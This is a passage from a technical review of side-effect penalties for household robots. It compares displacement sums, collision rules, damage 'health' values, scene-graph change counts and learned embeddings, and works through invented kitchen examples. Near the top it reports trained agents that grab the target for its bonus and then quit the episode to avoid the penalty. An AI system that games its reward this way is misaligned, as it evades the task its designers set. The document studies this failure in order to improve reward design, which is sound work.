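| Training | Delivered the object | Delivered it without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
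| Original reward first, penalty added later | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| λ adjusted automatically, starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |

All four trained for 45 million simulation steps. The agent in the third row trained without the penalty for the first 20 million.

Agents trained with the penalty from the start delivered fewer objects and made fewer clean deliveries than agents trained without it. Of the 20 training runs Ni and colleagues examined, some of which used extra training aids, 16 produced agents that succeeded less than 10% of the time. Because the original reward includes a bonus for picking up the target, these agents picked it up in 94.1% of episodes, collected the bonus, and ended the episode about seven steps later.

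Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose that when the penalty begins, a half-trained agent that carries on after the pick-up has a 2% chance of earning 10 points for the delivery, and shifts other objects by a total of 5 cm on average. It can expect to gain 0.2 points and lose 0.75, so quitting is better. Once it learns to quit, it gets no more practice at carrying, and its chance of delivering never improves. An agent that already delivers 80% of the time when the penalty begins can expect to gain 8 points and lose the same 0.75, so it has good reason to carry on. It can then raise its score further by bumping into fewer objects.

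This is the familiar failure of an agent that avoids penalties by doing nothing. A λ of 15 worked well for agents that had learned the task first, so the value was not too high in itself. Letting an algorithm adjust λ did not remove the need to train in the right order. When the algorithm started with λ at 15, the agents never delivered anything.

With the best training method, 80.1% of episodes ended in a delivery, but more than two in five of those also left something out of place. Results also depended heavily on the kitchen, with the group's best agents making clean deliveries in 29.7% of episodes in the five kitchens used for tuning and 47.1% in the five test kitchens.

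The rate of acceptable deliveries also depends heavily on the 1 cm limit. With a limit of one metre in total, the rate for the best agents rises to around 80%, which is nearly all their deliveries. So about a third of all episodes ended with a total displacement between one centimetre and one metre. The total doesn't show whether that displacement was, for example, a chair pushed aside or a glass on the floor.

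The simulator used the list of objects to calculate rewards, but the agents never had access to it. They acted on depth images, the goal's location and their own past actions. So a robot trained this way wouldn't need to track every object in a real kitchen. It would have to rely on habits from training, such as looking down as its first action, which the best agents nearly always did. But no penalty would be calculated in the kitchen, so a new kind of mistake wouldn't be registered.

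### Where an object ends up and how far it travelled

In about 5% of episodes, the agents with the later penalty moved other objects and then put them back, though nobody had shown them how. The telescoping sum rewards this behavior, and most owners would want it for a chair in a narrow passage. But the sum also gives no net penalty when the robot drags a wine glass around the counter and returns it to its place.

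In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) measured how far non-target objects ended up from their starting points, on average, and how long a path they took, for seven robot-control networks on simulated tabletop tasks. Some of these were vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot motions. Others also learn to predict what will happen next. For π0.5, which completed 96.6% of its tasks, the figures were 0.211 and 0.687. The path was more than three times as long as the final displacement, so a penalty on final displacement would miss most of the movement that π0.5 caused. For Cosmos Policy, the figures were 0.011 and 0.017.

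Path length never shrinks, so a robot that has pushed a chair aside is penalized again for putting it back, and it will leave the chair where it is unless something else rewards tidying up. On a real robot, path length also adds up the measurement error from every step. A stationary object that seems to jitter by 2 mm at each of 200 steps gets a path length of 40 cm.

Agboh and Dogar use a penalty related to path length. Their robot reaches for a can at the back of a crowded shelf, and a motion planner simulates many candidate movements and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. One term adds up the squared change in the objects' positions and velocities at each step. Because the changes are squared, slow pushes get a smaller penalty. Looking at positions only, the penalty for a 30 cm push is 0.09 if it happens in one step and 0.009 if the robot spreads it evenly over ten. This suits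 a shelf of cans, where a sudden shove does more harm than a gentle one, but a robot could also break a vase by pushing it slowly off the edge.

### How far is too far

Researchers who test robots often want a yes-or-no answer for each episode, so they set a threshold. Under the very strict rule in SafeLIBERO, a set of test scenes, an episode counts as a collision if the obstacle's displacement, summed over the three axes, exceeds 1 mm at any step. A 2 mm nudge is therefore a collision, even if the robot puts the obstacle back. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) uses this rule to evaluate a safety filter, which can replace a robot's proposed action with a safe one.

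Some obstacles in that evaluation move along a path scripted in the simulator. The program measures their displacement from the latest position the simulator commanded, so the scripted motion does not count against the robot. This amounts to an inaction baseline with a perfect prediction, which is easy to get because the experimenters scripted the motion.

Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, object to simple collision flags because these treat a 2 mm nudge of a cup like a sweep that knocks it off the table. Under their own rule, an episode contains a collision if any of the following happens:

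- an object other than the target moves more than 1 cm
- such an object turns by more than 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees
- the robot keeps pressing on fixed furniture with a force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar

They applied the rule to three vision-language-action models on 80 simulated tasks in an office, a study and two kitchens. In the cluttered scenes, a program placed between 6 and 15 extra objects where the robot's arm would normally pass. The best model, π0.5, completed 70% of its tasks in clean scenes, and 66% without a collision. In cluttered scenes it completed 61%, and 48% without a collision, so about one in five of its successes there involved a collision. The other two models scored lower on both measures.

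Clutter raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 disturbed a loose object from 0.03 to 0.27, while furniture contacts stayed at about 0.08. Six extra objects caused most of the increase. An ordinary kitchen counter usually holds more than six loose objects, so robots working there will probably disturb things often.

RoboPRO uses its rule to score robots, not to train them. The models learned by imitating 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner that avoids obstacles. On 12 of the tasks, a version of π0.5 trained only on cluttered scenes completed 38.3% of its cluttered episodes without a collision, compared with 15.8% for a version trained on the same number of demonstrations from clean scenes. So a robot can learn to disturb less without a penalty during training, at least if someone can supply thousands of demonstrations that avoid obstacles.

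The objection to simple flags also applies, though less strongly, to RoboPRO's rule. The rule ignores the 2 mm nudge but treats all movements above 1 cm alike, so a cup that slides 2 cm gets the same score as one that lands on the floor. Once a robot has moved one object too far, knocking over five more does not change the episode's result. Used as a training penalty, such a flag would not discourage further mistakes after the first. The sum used by Ni and colleagues avoids this problem, but it can fail an episode in which five objects have each shifted by a harmless 3 mm. The 6-degree limit also counts a plain round glass as moved if it has turned on the spot, which no owner would notice.

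Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, go further and argue that contact is often harmless. A robot that takes something off a bed may touch the mattress, and in a crowded cupboard it may have to move one thing to reach another. They propose scoring the consequences of contact. In their version of a household test, a robot gets no credit for putting away a kettle, mug or bottle if it leaves the object tilted more than 30 degrees from its original orientation or drops it on the way. An extended score also gives credit for safely handling other objects, such as a chopping board.

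Counting moved objects is closer to what an owner cares about, but the count covers only objects that appear in the task's description. Rasouli and colleagues chose this limit to keep the calculation manageable and to ensure that the robot is aware of every object counted. The limit is a serious restriction for side effects. In the first example of a side effect, the robot broke the vase because it was not part of the task, so this count would leave the vase out.

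### Toppling and damage

The distance an object moves is a poor measure of how bad a fall is. If a bottle 30 cm tall and 8 cm wide tips over and comes to rest beside the spot where it stood, its centre moves about 22 cm. At 15 points per metre, the penalty is 3.3 points, less than the 4.5 points for sliding a cereal box 30 cm. If the list records the position of the bottle's base instead, the movement is under 6 cm and the penalty is 0.85 points. The choice of reference point therefore affects the penalty for spilling wine, though the person choosing it probably won't think of that.

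Some motion planners therefore penalize toppling separately. Agboh and Dogar add a penalty of 1 for each object that has fallen over, however far it has moved, and another penalty of 1 if the robot hits something fixed, such as the shelf. The two penalties are weighted separately. The list must include orientations, which a sum of displacements ignores. Someone also has to know which objects have a right way up, since a ball cannot fall over and a fallen box of tissues matters less than a fallen bottle.

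Adding a toppling term fixes one known gap. Balaji and colleagues try to fill a larger one by adding a new number to every object in a simulator, its "health", which starts at 100 and falls as the object suffers damage. For mechanical damage, the program first calculates the load on the object. It splits the contact forces into a part along the object's acceleration, which is large in an impact, and a part across it, which is large when the robot squeezes the object or presses it against something. The load is a weighted sum of the two parts, and the damage at each step is

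damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

The threshold is the load the object can bear, and Λ sets how quickly it loses health above that. A wine glass gets a low threshold and a high Λ. Heat, cold and liquids have similar formulas. An object can now lose health without moving, so a penalty can count a cracked vase that is still in place.

Measuring health shows damage that completion rates miss. GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts, but in only 4% without damaging anything. When Balaji and colleagues subtracted damage from the reward, an agent trained from scratch to put down a plate did so safely more than 80% of the time. An agent trained on the task reward alone almost never did. Ni and colleagues' agents gave up under similar conditions. One possible reason for the difference is that contacts below the damage threshold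 carry no penalty, so an agent early in training can bump into things without learning to stop trying. Putting down a plate is also a much shorter task than carrying a mug across a kitchen.

The group also ran a small test of the approach on a real robot arm, which had to shelve a cereal box and pour water. One policy was trained only on demonstrations in which every object stayed healthy, and another on demonstrations from people who had no health display. In 10 trials of each task, the first policy behaved unsafely 15% of the time and the second 75% of the time, for example by toppling a bottle or spilling water on a laptop.

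People still have to set the objects' thresholds and rates by hand, although Balaji and colleagues expect language models to take over much of this work. A more serious limit is that health exists only in the simulator. No sensor on the real arm could measure it, so the experimenters judged damage by eye. A robot can learn in simulation to handle glasses gently, but in a real kitchen it cannot check the health of a vase it has just hit.

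### The test scene

The table gives scores for the six changes in the test kitchen, using the sum of displacements with λ = 15 and assuming the robot knows every position exactly. The mug is the target, so moving it to the shelf is not penalized.

| Change | Distance moved | Penalty | Collision under RoboPRO's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cloud | 0 | 0 | No |
| B: cereal box slides | 0.30 m | 4.5 | Yes |
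| C: vase cracks | 0 | 0 | No |
| D: plug comes out | 0.02 m if the plug is on the list, otherwise 0 | 0.3 or 0 | Yes if the plug is on the list, otherwise no |
| E: keys go into drawer | 1.20 m | 18 | Yes |
| F: juice on board | 0 | 0 | No |

Without the plug, the total is 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.50 metres, or 22.5 points. This is a clear improvement on pixels, because the cloud no longer counts and one of the harms, the loss of the keys, now has the highest score instead of one of the lowest.

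The penalty does not count the crack or the contamination, because neither the vase nor the chopping board has moved. If a robot can either slide the cereal box out of its way or squeeze past and crack the vase, it will save 4.5 points by cracking the vase. RoboPRO's force limit would not prevent this, because it applies only to fixed furniture.

The penalty for moving the plug depends on whether the list of objects includes it separately. If the freezer and its cable are a single object, the freezer has not moved and the penalty is zero. If the plug has its own entry, the penalty is 0.3 points, a fifteenth of the penalty for moving the cereal box. RoboPRO's rule does better here because the plug moved 2 cm, which is over the limit. But the rule would also have flagged a plug that shifted 2 cm on a loose cable and stayed in contact.

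Under that rule the box and the keys count alike, and because each episode has only one flag, a robot that moved only the cereal box would get the same result as one that caused all six changes. The sum penalizes moving the keys four times as much as moving the box, but only because the keys travelled four times as far. A list of positions does not record that the keys are inside something, so the penalty would still have been 18 points if the robot had moved them 1.20 metres along the counter and left them in plain view. If it had dropped them into a drawer 15 cm directly below, the penalty would have been 2.25 points, half that for the box.

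## Scene graphs and named relations

A scene graph describes a scene by its objects, called nodes, their properties, and the named relations between them, called edges. It can record that the keys are inside the drawer, which a list of positions cannot. In the test kitchen, the drawer is a node, "closed" is one of its properties, and "keys on counter" is an edge from the keys to the counter. A penalty on this description counts how many such facts have changed. It does not include distances, so sliding the cereal box 30 cm adds nothing to the penalty as long as the box stays on the counter.

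### How a robot builds a scene graph

Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, describe a system that builds a graph from colour and depth images taken at known camera positions. It has four steps:

1. Segment the images. A neural network outlines every region that looks like a separate object, without naming it.
2. Merge the views. The program uses the depth readings to turn each region into a cloud of 3D points, and compares it with the objects already in the map. The comparison adds two numbers, one for how much the points overlap and one for how alike the regions look. If no object is similar enough, the program starts a new one.
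3. Label the objects. A vision-language model describes each object in up to ten of its clearest views, and GPT-4 condenses these descriptions into one.
4. Infer the relations. The program measures how much the boxes around each pair of objects overlap, and keeps just enough pairs to connect the objects in a tree. For each of these pairs, GPT-4 receives the two descriptions and positions and names the likely relation, such as "a on b".

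The last step limits what a penalty could detect. A tree that connects 40 objects has 39 edges, but there are 780 pairs of objects, so the graph contains no relation for most pairs. GPT-4 also infers each relation from text and coordinates, without the image. Given a "plug" and a "wall socket" 2 cm apart, it will probably answer that the plug is in the socket. The program treats points up to 2.5 cm apart as matching, and the freezer plug has moved less than that.

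Later systems make fewer mistakes with labels. *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025) builds graphs from single images. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-3DSG*, render a new view of each object from a good angle and check the original descriptions against it. Madhavaram, Sengar and colleagues (2026), in *VIZOR*, name a relation for every pair of objects in both directions, or 420 relations in a room with 21 objects. All four groups tested their systems on 3D reconstructions of rooms and offices from the same dataset, and counted a label or relation as correct if at least two of three human judges accepted it.

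| System | Correct labels | Correct relations |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 71% | 88% |
| *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph* | 74% | 67% |
| Chang and colleagues | 82% | 91% |
| Madhavaram and colleagues | 88% | 67% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each group used its own judges. When Chang and colleagues had ConceptGraphs judged again, it got 68% for labels and 82% for relations. The systems also predict different sets of relations. Chang and colleagues allow only eight: "on", "in" and "part of", each in both directions, plus "near" and "none". Their graphs had between 22 and 35 correct relations per scene, whereas Madhavaram and colleagues predicted 276 on average, including directions such as "left" and "behind".

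These percentages exclude objects that the system never found. Gu and colleagues report that their system sometimes misses small or thin objects, and the 2025 system had trouble with small or visually subtle ones. Keys and plugs are small, so the graph may omit two of the objects that matter most in the test scene.

### Counting the changes

Let N, P and E be the sets of nodes, properties and edges in the current graph, and N₀, P₀ and E₀ the same sets in the baseline graph. A simple deviation measure is

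d = |N △ N₀| + |P △ P₀| + |E △ E₀|

where △ picks out the items that are in one set but not the other, and the bars count them. Each fact added or removed costs 1. The task calls for moving the mug, so the count leaves out the mug's own relations.

| Change | Objects and places only | With extra words | What changes in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cloud | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| B: cereal box slides | 0 | 0 | Nothing: the box is still on the counter |
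| C: vase cracks | 0 | 1 | Adds "vase cracked" |
| D: plug comes out | 0 | 1 | Removes "freezer plugged in" |
| E: keys go into drawer | 2 | 2 | Removes "keys on counter", adds "keys inside drawer" |
| F: juice on board | 0 | 1 | Adds "board contaminated" |
| Total | 2 | 5 | |

If the robot applies the extra words correctly, every harm scores higher than every harmless change, which was not true of any description in the earlier sections. A robot that has to choose between sliding the cereal box and cracking the vase now has a reason to slide the box, whereas both choices would score zero without the word "cracked".

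The sizes of the scores mean very little. Moving the keys scores twice as much as the crack only because moving an object removes one relation and adds another. If the vocabulary had both "intact" and "cracked", the crack would also score 2. Carrying a newspaper from the counter to the table scores 2 too, although nobody minds. And if the robot drops the newspaper on top of the keys, the keys are still on the counter, so the graph does not change unless it includes a relation such as "under". A designer can give each kind of change its own weight, but then somebody has to choose the weights in addition to the vocabulary.

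This formula assumes that the objects in the two graphs have already been matched. If they haven't, the robot can use the graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of additions, removals and substitutions that turns one graph into the other. Its program must search for the best way to pair the objects, and ten objects can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. *3D Scene Graphs* (2026), a survey, notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Labels narrow the search by ruling out pairs such as a mug and a freezer.

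The two measures can also disagree. Suppose the robot swaps two identical glasses, one on the counter and one on the shelf. The measure that tracks which glass is which scores the swap as 4, but the graph edit distance is 0. Zero is the better answer if both glasses are clean, but not if somebody was drinking from one of them.

### Small movements and perception errors

A named relation either holds or doesn't, so a tiny movement can be penalized as much as a large one. Suppose two objects are "near" each other if they are less than 10 cm apart. If a spoon moves from 9.9 cm to 10.1 cm from a bowl, the relation no longer holds and the penalty is 1, the same as for the cracked vase. If the spoon is about that far from five objects, a 2 mm nudge can produce a penalty of 5, as much as for everything in the test scene. The designer can use two thresholds, so that "near" starts to hold when the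 distance falls below 9 cm and stops when it rises above 11 cm. This keeps the relation from flickering when the spoon lies still, but a 2 cm push can still change it.

Including "near" would also change the score of the cereal box. If the box slides away from the toaster and ends up beside the bread bin, it loses one relation and gains another, so it receives the same penalty as the lost keys.

Directions cause a different problem. Madhavaram and colleagues point out that some datasets define "left" and "right" from the position of the person who labelled the scene. A robot that walks to the other side of the table can then reverse many relations without touching anything, much as camera movement dominated the pixel penalty. They instead define directions by the front of each object, so that a lamp is to the left of an armchair wherever the viewer stands. But then turning the armchair changes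 its relations to everything else in the room. In a room with 21 objects, that can change 20 relations and add 40 to the penalty. The system also has to work out where the front of each object is, and its judges accepted only 65% of its answers. A round vase has no front, so if the system picks a different one next time, the vase will seem to have turned.

Labelling mistakes can add even more. Suppose a robot builds one graph before its task and another afterwards, each with 40 objects and 82% of the labels correct, as in the work of Chang and colleagues. If the errors are random, about 12 objects will have the right label in one graph and the wrong one in the other. Changing a label counts as removing one node and adding another, so these errors add 24 to the total, compared with 5 for the real changes. The true figure should be lower, because a real robot's errors are not fully random,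 and an object seen twice from the same side will usually get the same label. But even correct labels can differ. The judges for Chang and colleagues accepted both "a wooden table" and "a brown desk" for the same object, and a program that compares words would count this as a change.

Objects can also affect each other's labels. In one of the group's examples, a vase stood in front of a table, and the vision-language model described the table as a vase in several views. If a robot moved that vase, the table's label might change too.

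A robot can avoid much of this by keeping one graph and updating it. *OpenSplatGraph* (2026) keeps such a graph and gives each object a fixed identity. The robot then has to decide when an object has really gone. In a simulated test by Gu and colleagues, the robot deleted objects from its map when it no longer saw them. If a cupboard door swings open and hides a jar, a penalty based on such a map could count the jar as removed.

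The vocabulary also affects errors. *OpenSplatGraph* can generate relations that no fixed list contains, such as "same object type", so it can express more, but it can also describe one fact in several ways. Chang and colleagues chose their eight relations partly to eliminate synonyms. A fixed vocabulary is safer for a penalty because the same scene is more likely to produce the same graph, but none of their eight relations describes a plug that has lost contact with its socket.

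### A richer vocabulary

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the household test that Rasouli and colleagues adapted, shows how large a fixed vocabulary can become. Li, Zhang and colleagues asked 1,461 people which chores they would like a robot to do, and used the answers to choose 1,000 activities. They describe the start and goal of each activity in logical statements, such as "the food is frozen" or "the plate is on the table". Their simulator, OmniGibson, tracks physical quantities and turns them into these statements.

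| Quantity | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| Current temperature | "Frozen" below 0 °C, "heated" above 75 °C, "on fire" above 300 °C |
| Highest temperature so far | "Cooked" or "burnt", with limits for each type of food |
| Liquid absorbed | "Soaked" from 50 simulated particles of a given liquid |
| Amount of a substance on the surface | "Covered" above a minimum amount |
| Position of a door or drawer | "Open" beyond 5% of its range |
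| Contact with a switch | "Switched on" or "switched off" |
| Force of contact | "Broken" above a limit for each type of object |

This is enough to express some of the harms in the test scene. "Broken" could cover the vase, though a hairline crack and a heap of shards would get the same score. OmniGibson's *Object States* documentation describes an "attached to" relation that could link the plug and the socket, but no state for a contaminated object. "Covered" might work instead if somebody had defined chicken juice as a substance, but a thin film could fall below the minimum amount.

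A penalty calculated when the robot puts down the mug would miss the thawing food, because the peas are still frozen and the statement "peas frozen" has not changed. An inaction rollout over the next few hours could predict that it will. Each pack that thaws would then add 1 to the penalty, so the penalty for pulling out the plug would be higher if the freezer is full, which is sensible.

A rich vocabulary also causes harmless changes to be penalized. Wetting a sponge makes it "soaked" and adds 1 to the penalty, as much as breaking the vase does. Leaving a drawer open by slightly more than 5% of its range also adds 1.

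To save computation, OmniGibson does not store every quantity for every object. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that an apple needs a temperature but a table probably does not, at least for these activities. If a robot put a hot pan on such a table, the description would not record that the wood had become hot. The designers chose what to store based on what the activities require, which leaves out many side effects. The simulator also has direct access to every temperature it stores, whereas a real robot would have to measure them.

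### Final states and events along the way

The OmniGibson simulator stores the highest temperature a potato has reached, so a cooked potato still counts as cooked after it cools. Most entries in a scene graph describe only the current state. If a robot drops a plate, picks it up and puts it back, the final graph can be identical to the first.

The official score for BEHAVIOR-1K has the same gap. Rasouli and colleagues studied the two best entries in a 2025 competition that used 50 of the activities, with 10 variations of each. Both were vision-language-action models. The official measure, the Q-score, is the share of an activity's goals that are true at the end. If there are N goals, and gᵢ is 1 when goal i is true and 0 otherwise, then

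Q = (g₁ + … + g_N) / N

The goals mention only the objects the robot has to place or change, so the robot can drop an appliance on the way to the cabinet, or leave the chopping board on the floor, without lowering its score.

The safety score, sQ, applies the group's rules on tilting and dropping by replacing each gᵢ with gᵢ · pᵢ · hᵢ. The placement term pᵢ is 0 after a tilt, and the handling term hᵢ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled something fragile, electrical or full. In one example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. It puts all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the cabinet open, so Q is 3/4 and sQ is 2/4.

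The extended score, seQ, adds M goals for supporting objects such as a table. The robot fails one of these if it knocks the object down or moves it more than 10 cm. In one attempt to pack a lunch box, the robot met four of six goals and kept the box in place but dropped the chopping board. The seQ for this attempt is (4 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 0.625.

Rasouli and colleagues reran both models on 20 of the activities. The table gives averages, including what seQ would have been if the robot had left every supporting object safely in place.

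| Score | RLC (winner) | Comet (runner-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| sQ | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| seQ with no harm to supporting objects | 0.395 | 0.338 |
| seQ | 0.356 | 0.304 |

On average, sQ was 7% lower than Q for RLC and 10% lower for Comet. The largest drop was in rearranging the kitchen, where RLC's score fell from 0.275 to 0.175 and Comet's from 0.200 to 0.050. Harm to supporting objects lowered seQ by about 10% for both models.

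These small score reductions understate how often things went wrong. RLC mishandled a target object in 17 of the 20 activities, but its sQ was lower than its Q in only 7. If a robot drops a toy and never gets it into the box, the goal already counts as failed, so the drop doesn't lower the score further. RLC averaged 1.1 such violations when collecting toys and lost no points for them. Both models also failed many activities early, for instance because they could not grasp an object, and so had less opportunity to do damage. A more capable robot would get further and might lose more points.

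The absolute scores are unreliable. When the group repeated the competition with RLC's published model, the results for three activities differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points. This matters less when comparing Q and sQ, because both come from the same attempts.

Using seQ as a reward would be a mistake because a robot earns points for objects it never touches. RLC met none of the goals for cooking cabbage but got an seQ of 0.389. It would have scored at least 0.556 by standing still.

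Eight robotics experts also watched 500 recordings of RLC to find out why it failed. Failed grasps were the most common cause, but collisions were also frequent, almost always with something the robot was not handling. In some recordings the robot mixed up its tasks and put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. A penalty on the complete scene graph would count the misplaced shoe, because it compares all relations, not only the goals, but it would still miss a plate that the robot dropped and put back.

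Penalizing every change in the graph as it happens would catch such events. But then, as with path length, the robot is penalized again for undoing a change, so opening and closing a drawer gives a total penalty of 2. A more selective method is to add properties that never reset, such as "has been dropped". The handling term hᵢ and the highest temperature in OmniGibson both work this way. The final graph then contains a trace of the event, provided that somebody listed the event in advance and the robot detected it.

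### Graphs that keep only what the tasks need

A house contains far more objects and parts than a robot can usefully track, so some researchers use the robot's tasks to choose what goes into the graph. Maggio, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, give the example of a piano. A robot moving the piano can treat it as one object, but a robot playing it needs to represent each key, and a robot tuning it also needs to represent the strings and pins. Their system, Clio, starts with a list of tasks in ordinary language and builds a graph for those tasks as the robot explores.

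Clio first cuts the scene into many small pieces, X. It then groups them into a smaller set of objects, X̃, that should still be informative about the tasks, Y. It looks for the grouping that makes this expression as small as possible:

I(X; X̃) − β · I(X̃; Y)

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is high when the grouping preserves a lot of detail. The second term, weighted by β, is high when the groups show which task each piece belongs to. This is called the information bottleneck.

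Clio uses CLIP, a neural network that measures how well a text fits an image, to estimate which task a piece belongs to. Pieces that fit no task well enough go to an extra "null task". Clio then repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces, starting with those whose merger loses the least information about the tasks.

Clio works well for its purpose. In an office, its first stage produced 1,883 pieces, which its real-time version reduced to 49 objects. ConceptGraphs kept 751 objects in the same office. Clio scored 0.60 on a combined measure of how completely and precisely it found the objects needed for the tasks, while ConceptGraphs scored 0.13.

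The same selection removes what a side-effect penalty needs. For example, if four equally likely pieces are a mug, a kettle, a vase and a freezer plug, and the tasks are "bring the mug" and "fill the kettle", then the vase and the plug are assigned to the null task.

| Grouping | I(X; X̃) | I(X̃; Y) | Expression to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 2 − 1.5β |
| Vase and plug together | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 − 1.5β |
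| Everything together | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Keeping the vase and the plug apart costs half a bit and provides no information about the tasks. The second grouping therefore beats the first for every value of β, and is the best one whenever β is above 1. Raising β does not help, because it multiplies a gain of zero. In practice the vase and the plug are too far apart for Clio to merge them, but it keeps only objects that are relevant to a task, so neither appears in the finished graph, and no penalty on that graph can register the crack. (Embeddings trained only to predict task reward can lose the vase in the same way.)

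Adding "leave things as they were" to the list of tasks might not stop the method from merging the vase with the plug. The method allows such a task, since Maggio and colleagues intend the list to cover everything the robot will do, perhaps over its whole lifetime. But CLIP compares the words with a picture, and these words do not describe any particular object. A vase might match them so poorly that it stays in the null task. If every leftover object did match them, and equally well, the vase and the plug would both move from the null task to the new one. The figures in the table would stay the same, and merging the two objects would still save half a bit.

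The reply works only if Y contains the condition of each object separately, such as whether the vase is whole, whether the plug is in and where the keys are. Each of these details is then informative about a task, and with a high enough β the graph keeps them all. This protects the vase, but the graph is no longer small, because it also includes the spoon, the newspaper and everything else whose movement nobody minds.

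A shorter list of specific tasks, such as "keep the freezer plugged in" and "do not break the vase", avoids this. But someone then has to write the list, which a side-effect penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. A compromise is to name broad groups, such as "do not break anything fragile", and use CLIP to find the wine glasses. Maggio and colleagues tested Clio with tasks that name the object to look for, such as "get textbooks" and "clean backpacks", so their results are weak evidence that it would recognize everything breakable in a kitchen. The graph would also need a property such as "cracked", because Clio groups pieces into objects but does not record their condition.

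## Embeddings learned by neural networks

With object lists and scene graphs, a designer decides in advance what the robot records about a scene. A neural network can instead learn a description from data, so nobody has to define a vase or choose a vocabulary of relations. The network's encoder summarizes each observation as a list of numbers called an embedding (many papers call it a latent). One encoder discussed below takes two colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and the position and velocity of a ball, and produces 192 numbers. The simplest penalty on an embedding is λ times the distance between the current list and the baseline list.

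An embedding can also make the baseline easier to predict. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the embedding will change when the robot acts. A robot with such a model can estimate what the embedding of a kitchen would be if it had done nothing, without predicting every pixel. But the information in an embedding depends on the training objective, and designers usually pick an objective that helps the robot finish its task.

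### Why the distances have no fixed meaning

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. One is 0 if the vase is whole and 1 if it has cracked, and the other is the position of the cereal box in metres. Cracking the vase changes the embedding by 1, and sliding the box 30 cm changes it by 0.3. Now suppose the encoder multiplies the vase number by 0.01 and the next layer of the network multiplies it by 100. The network makes the same predictions, so training doesn't favour either version. But the crack now changes the embedding by only 0.01, a thirtieth of the change for the box.

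In a real embedding, each number usually mixes several aspects of the scene, so a designer can't make the vase count for more by finding its number and raising the weight. Some training methods set the scale by spreading the embeddings evenly in all directions. The weight of a change then depends on how much the changed aspect of the scene varied in the training data, which has little to do with harm.

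### Rebuilding the image

One common objective is reconstruction. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the embedding, and training reduces the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If the embedding is too short to record everything, the error is smallest when the embedding leaves out the details that add least to it. In the test kitchen, leaving out the cloud adds 16,384 × 0.05², or about 41, compared with 40 × 0.3², or 3.6, for the crack in the vase and 0.4 for the freezer plug. An encoder with room for only one of the three should therefore keep the cloud.

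Researchers who build world models also object to reconstruction because it can hurt task performance. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) explain in *R2-Dreamer* that large backgrounds dominate the training signal, at the expense of small objects that matter for the task. They made tests in which the important objects are unusually small, such as a target shrunk to a third of its normal size, and report substantial gains from replacing reconstruction with another objective. *TaskSense* (2026) also links reconstruction to poor performance when the relevant objects fill little of the image.

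In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested what such an embedding contains. In their simulation, an agent's actions changed an object's colour, shape and size, while the object's position and the background video changed at random. DreamerV3, a widely used world model that relies on reconstruction, recorded the random position almost exactly but lost track of the shape when it predicted 15 steps ahead. A penalty based on this embedding would count random movement as a side effect and could miss a change that the agent caused.

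A longer embedding could keep the crack as well. But training an encoder to reconstruct its input does not reward it for discarding distractions, as *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out, so the embedding would still include the cloud. The designer would then have to find a distance that gives more weight to the crack, as with the raw pixels.

### Encoders trained on images in general

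Many robots use an encoder that others have trained on a large and varied collection of images. A common way to train an encoder without labels is to compare altered copies of the same image, which teaches the encoder to ignore whatever the alterations change. For example, CURL, a method for reinforcement learning, crops an image at random in two different ways and trains the encoder to bring the embeddings of the two crops together while keeping them apart from those of other images' crops.

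If the alterations include changes in brightness, the cloud may disappear from the embedding, which would help a side-effect penalty. Other alterations remove information the penalty needs. Morihira and colleagues warn that random shifts can discard small objects, and that altering colours is harmful when colour matters. An encoder that ignores colour could miss a wine stain on a carpet or a scorch mark on a worktop.

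In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) tried using distances between embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, to measure how close chocolates on a table were to a forbidden area. The distances were noisy and did not capture small differences in position. This is only moderate evidence against DINOv2, because they had condensed its output from 256 lists of numbers, one for each patch of the image, into a single list, which probably removed much of the information about where things were.

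### Predicting the robot's own action

Another objective, called inverse dynamics, trains a network to infer which action the robot took from the embeddings of the observations before and after it. Anything the robot's actions do not affect is useless for this task, so training does not push the encoder to record it. The embedding should therefore leave out the cloud. This looks like a good match for a side-effect penalty, because a side effect is by definition a change that the robot caused.

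In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study world models that learn by predicting the next embedding instead of rebuilding the image, with an extra term that prevents all embeddings from becoming the same. They prove that such training can reach its lowest possible error even when the encoder has dropped every quantity that grows out of control without correction.

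Suppose a robot carries a tray of plates. Without correction, the tray's tilt doubles at every step, while its sideways speed halves. Each push by the robot changes both. An encoder that records only the speed can predict the next speed perfectly, so it doesn't need to record the tilt, even though the tilt will make the plates fall.

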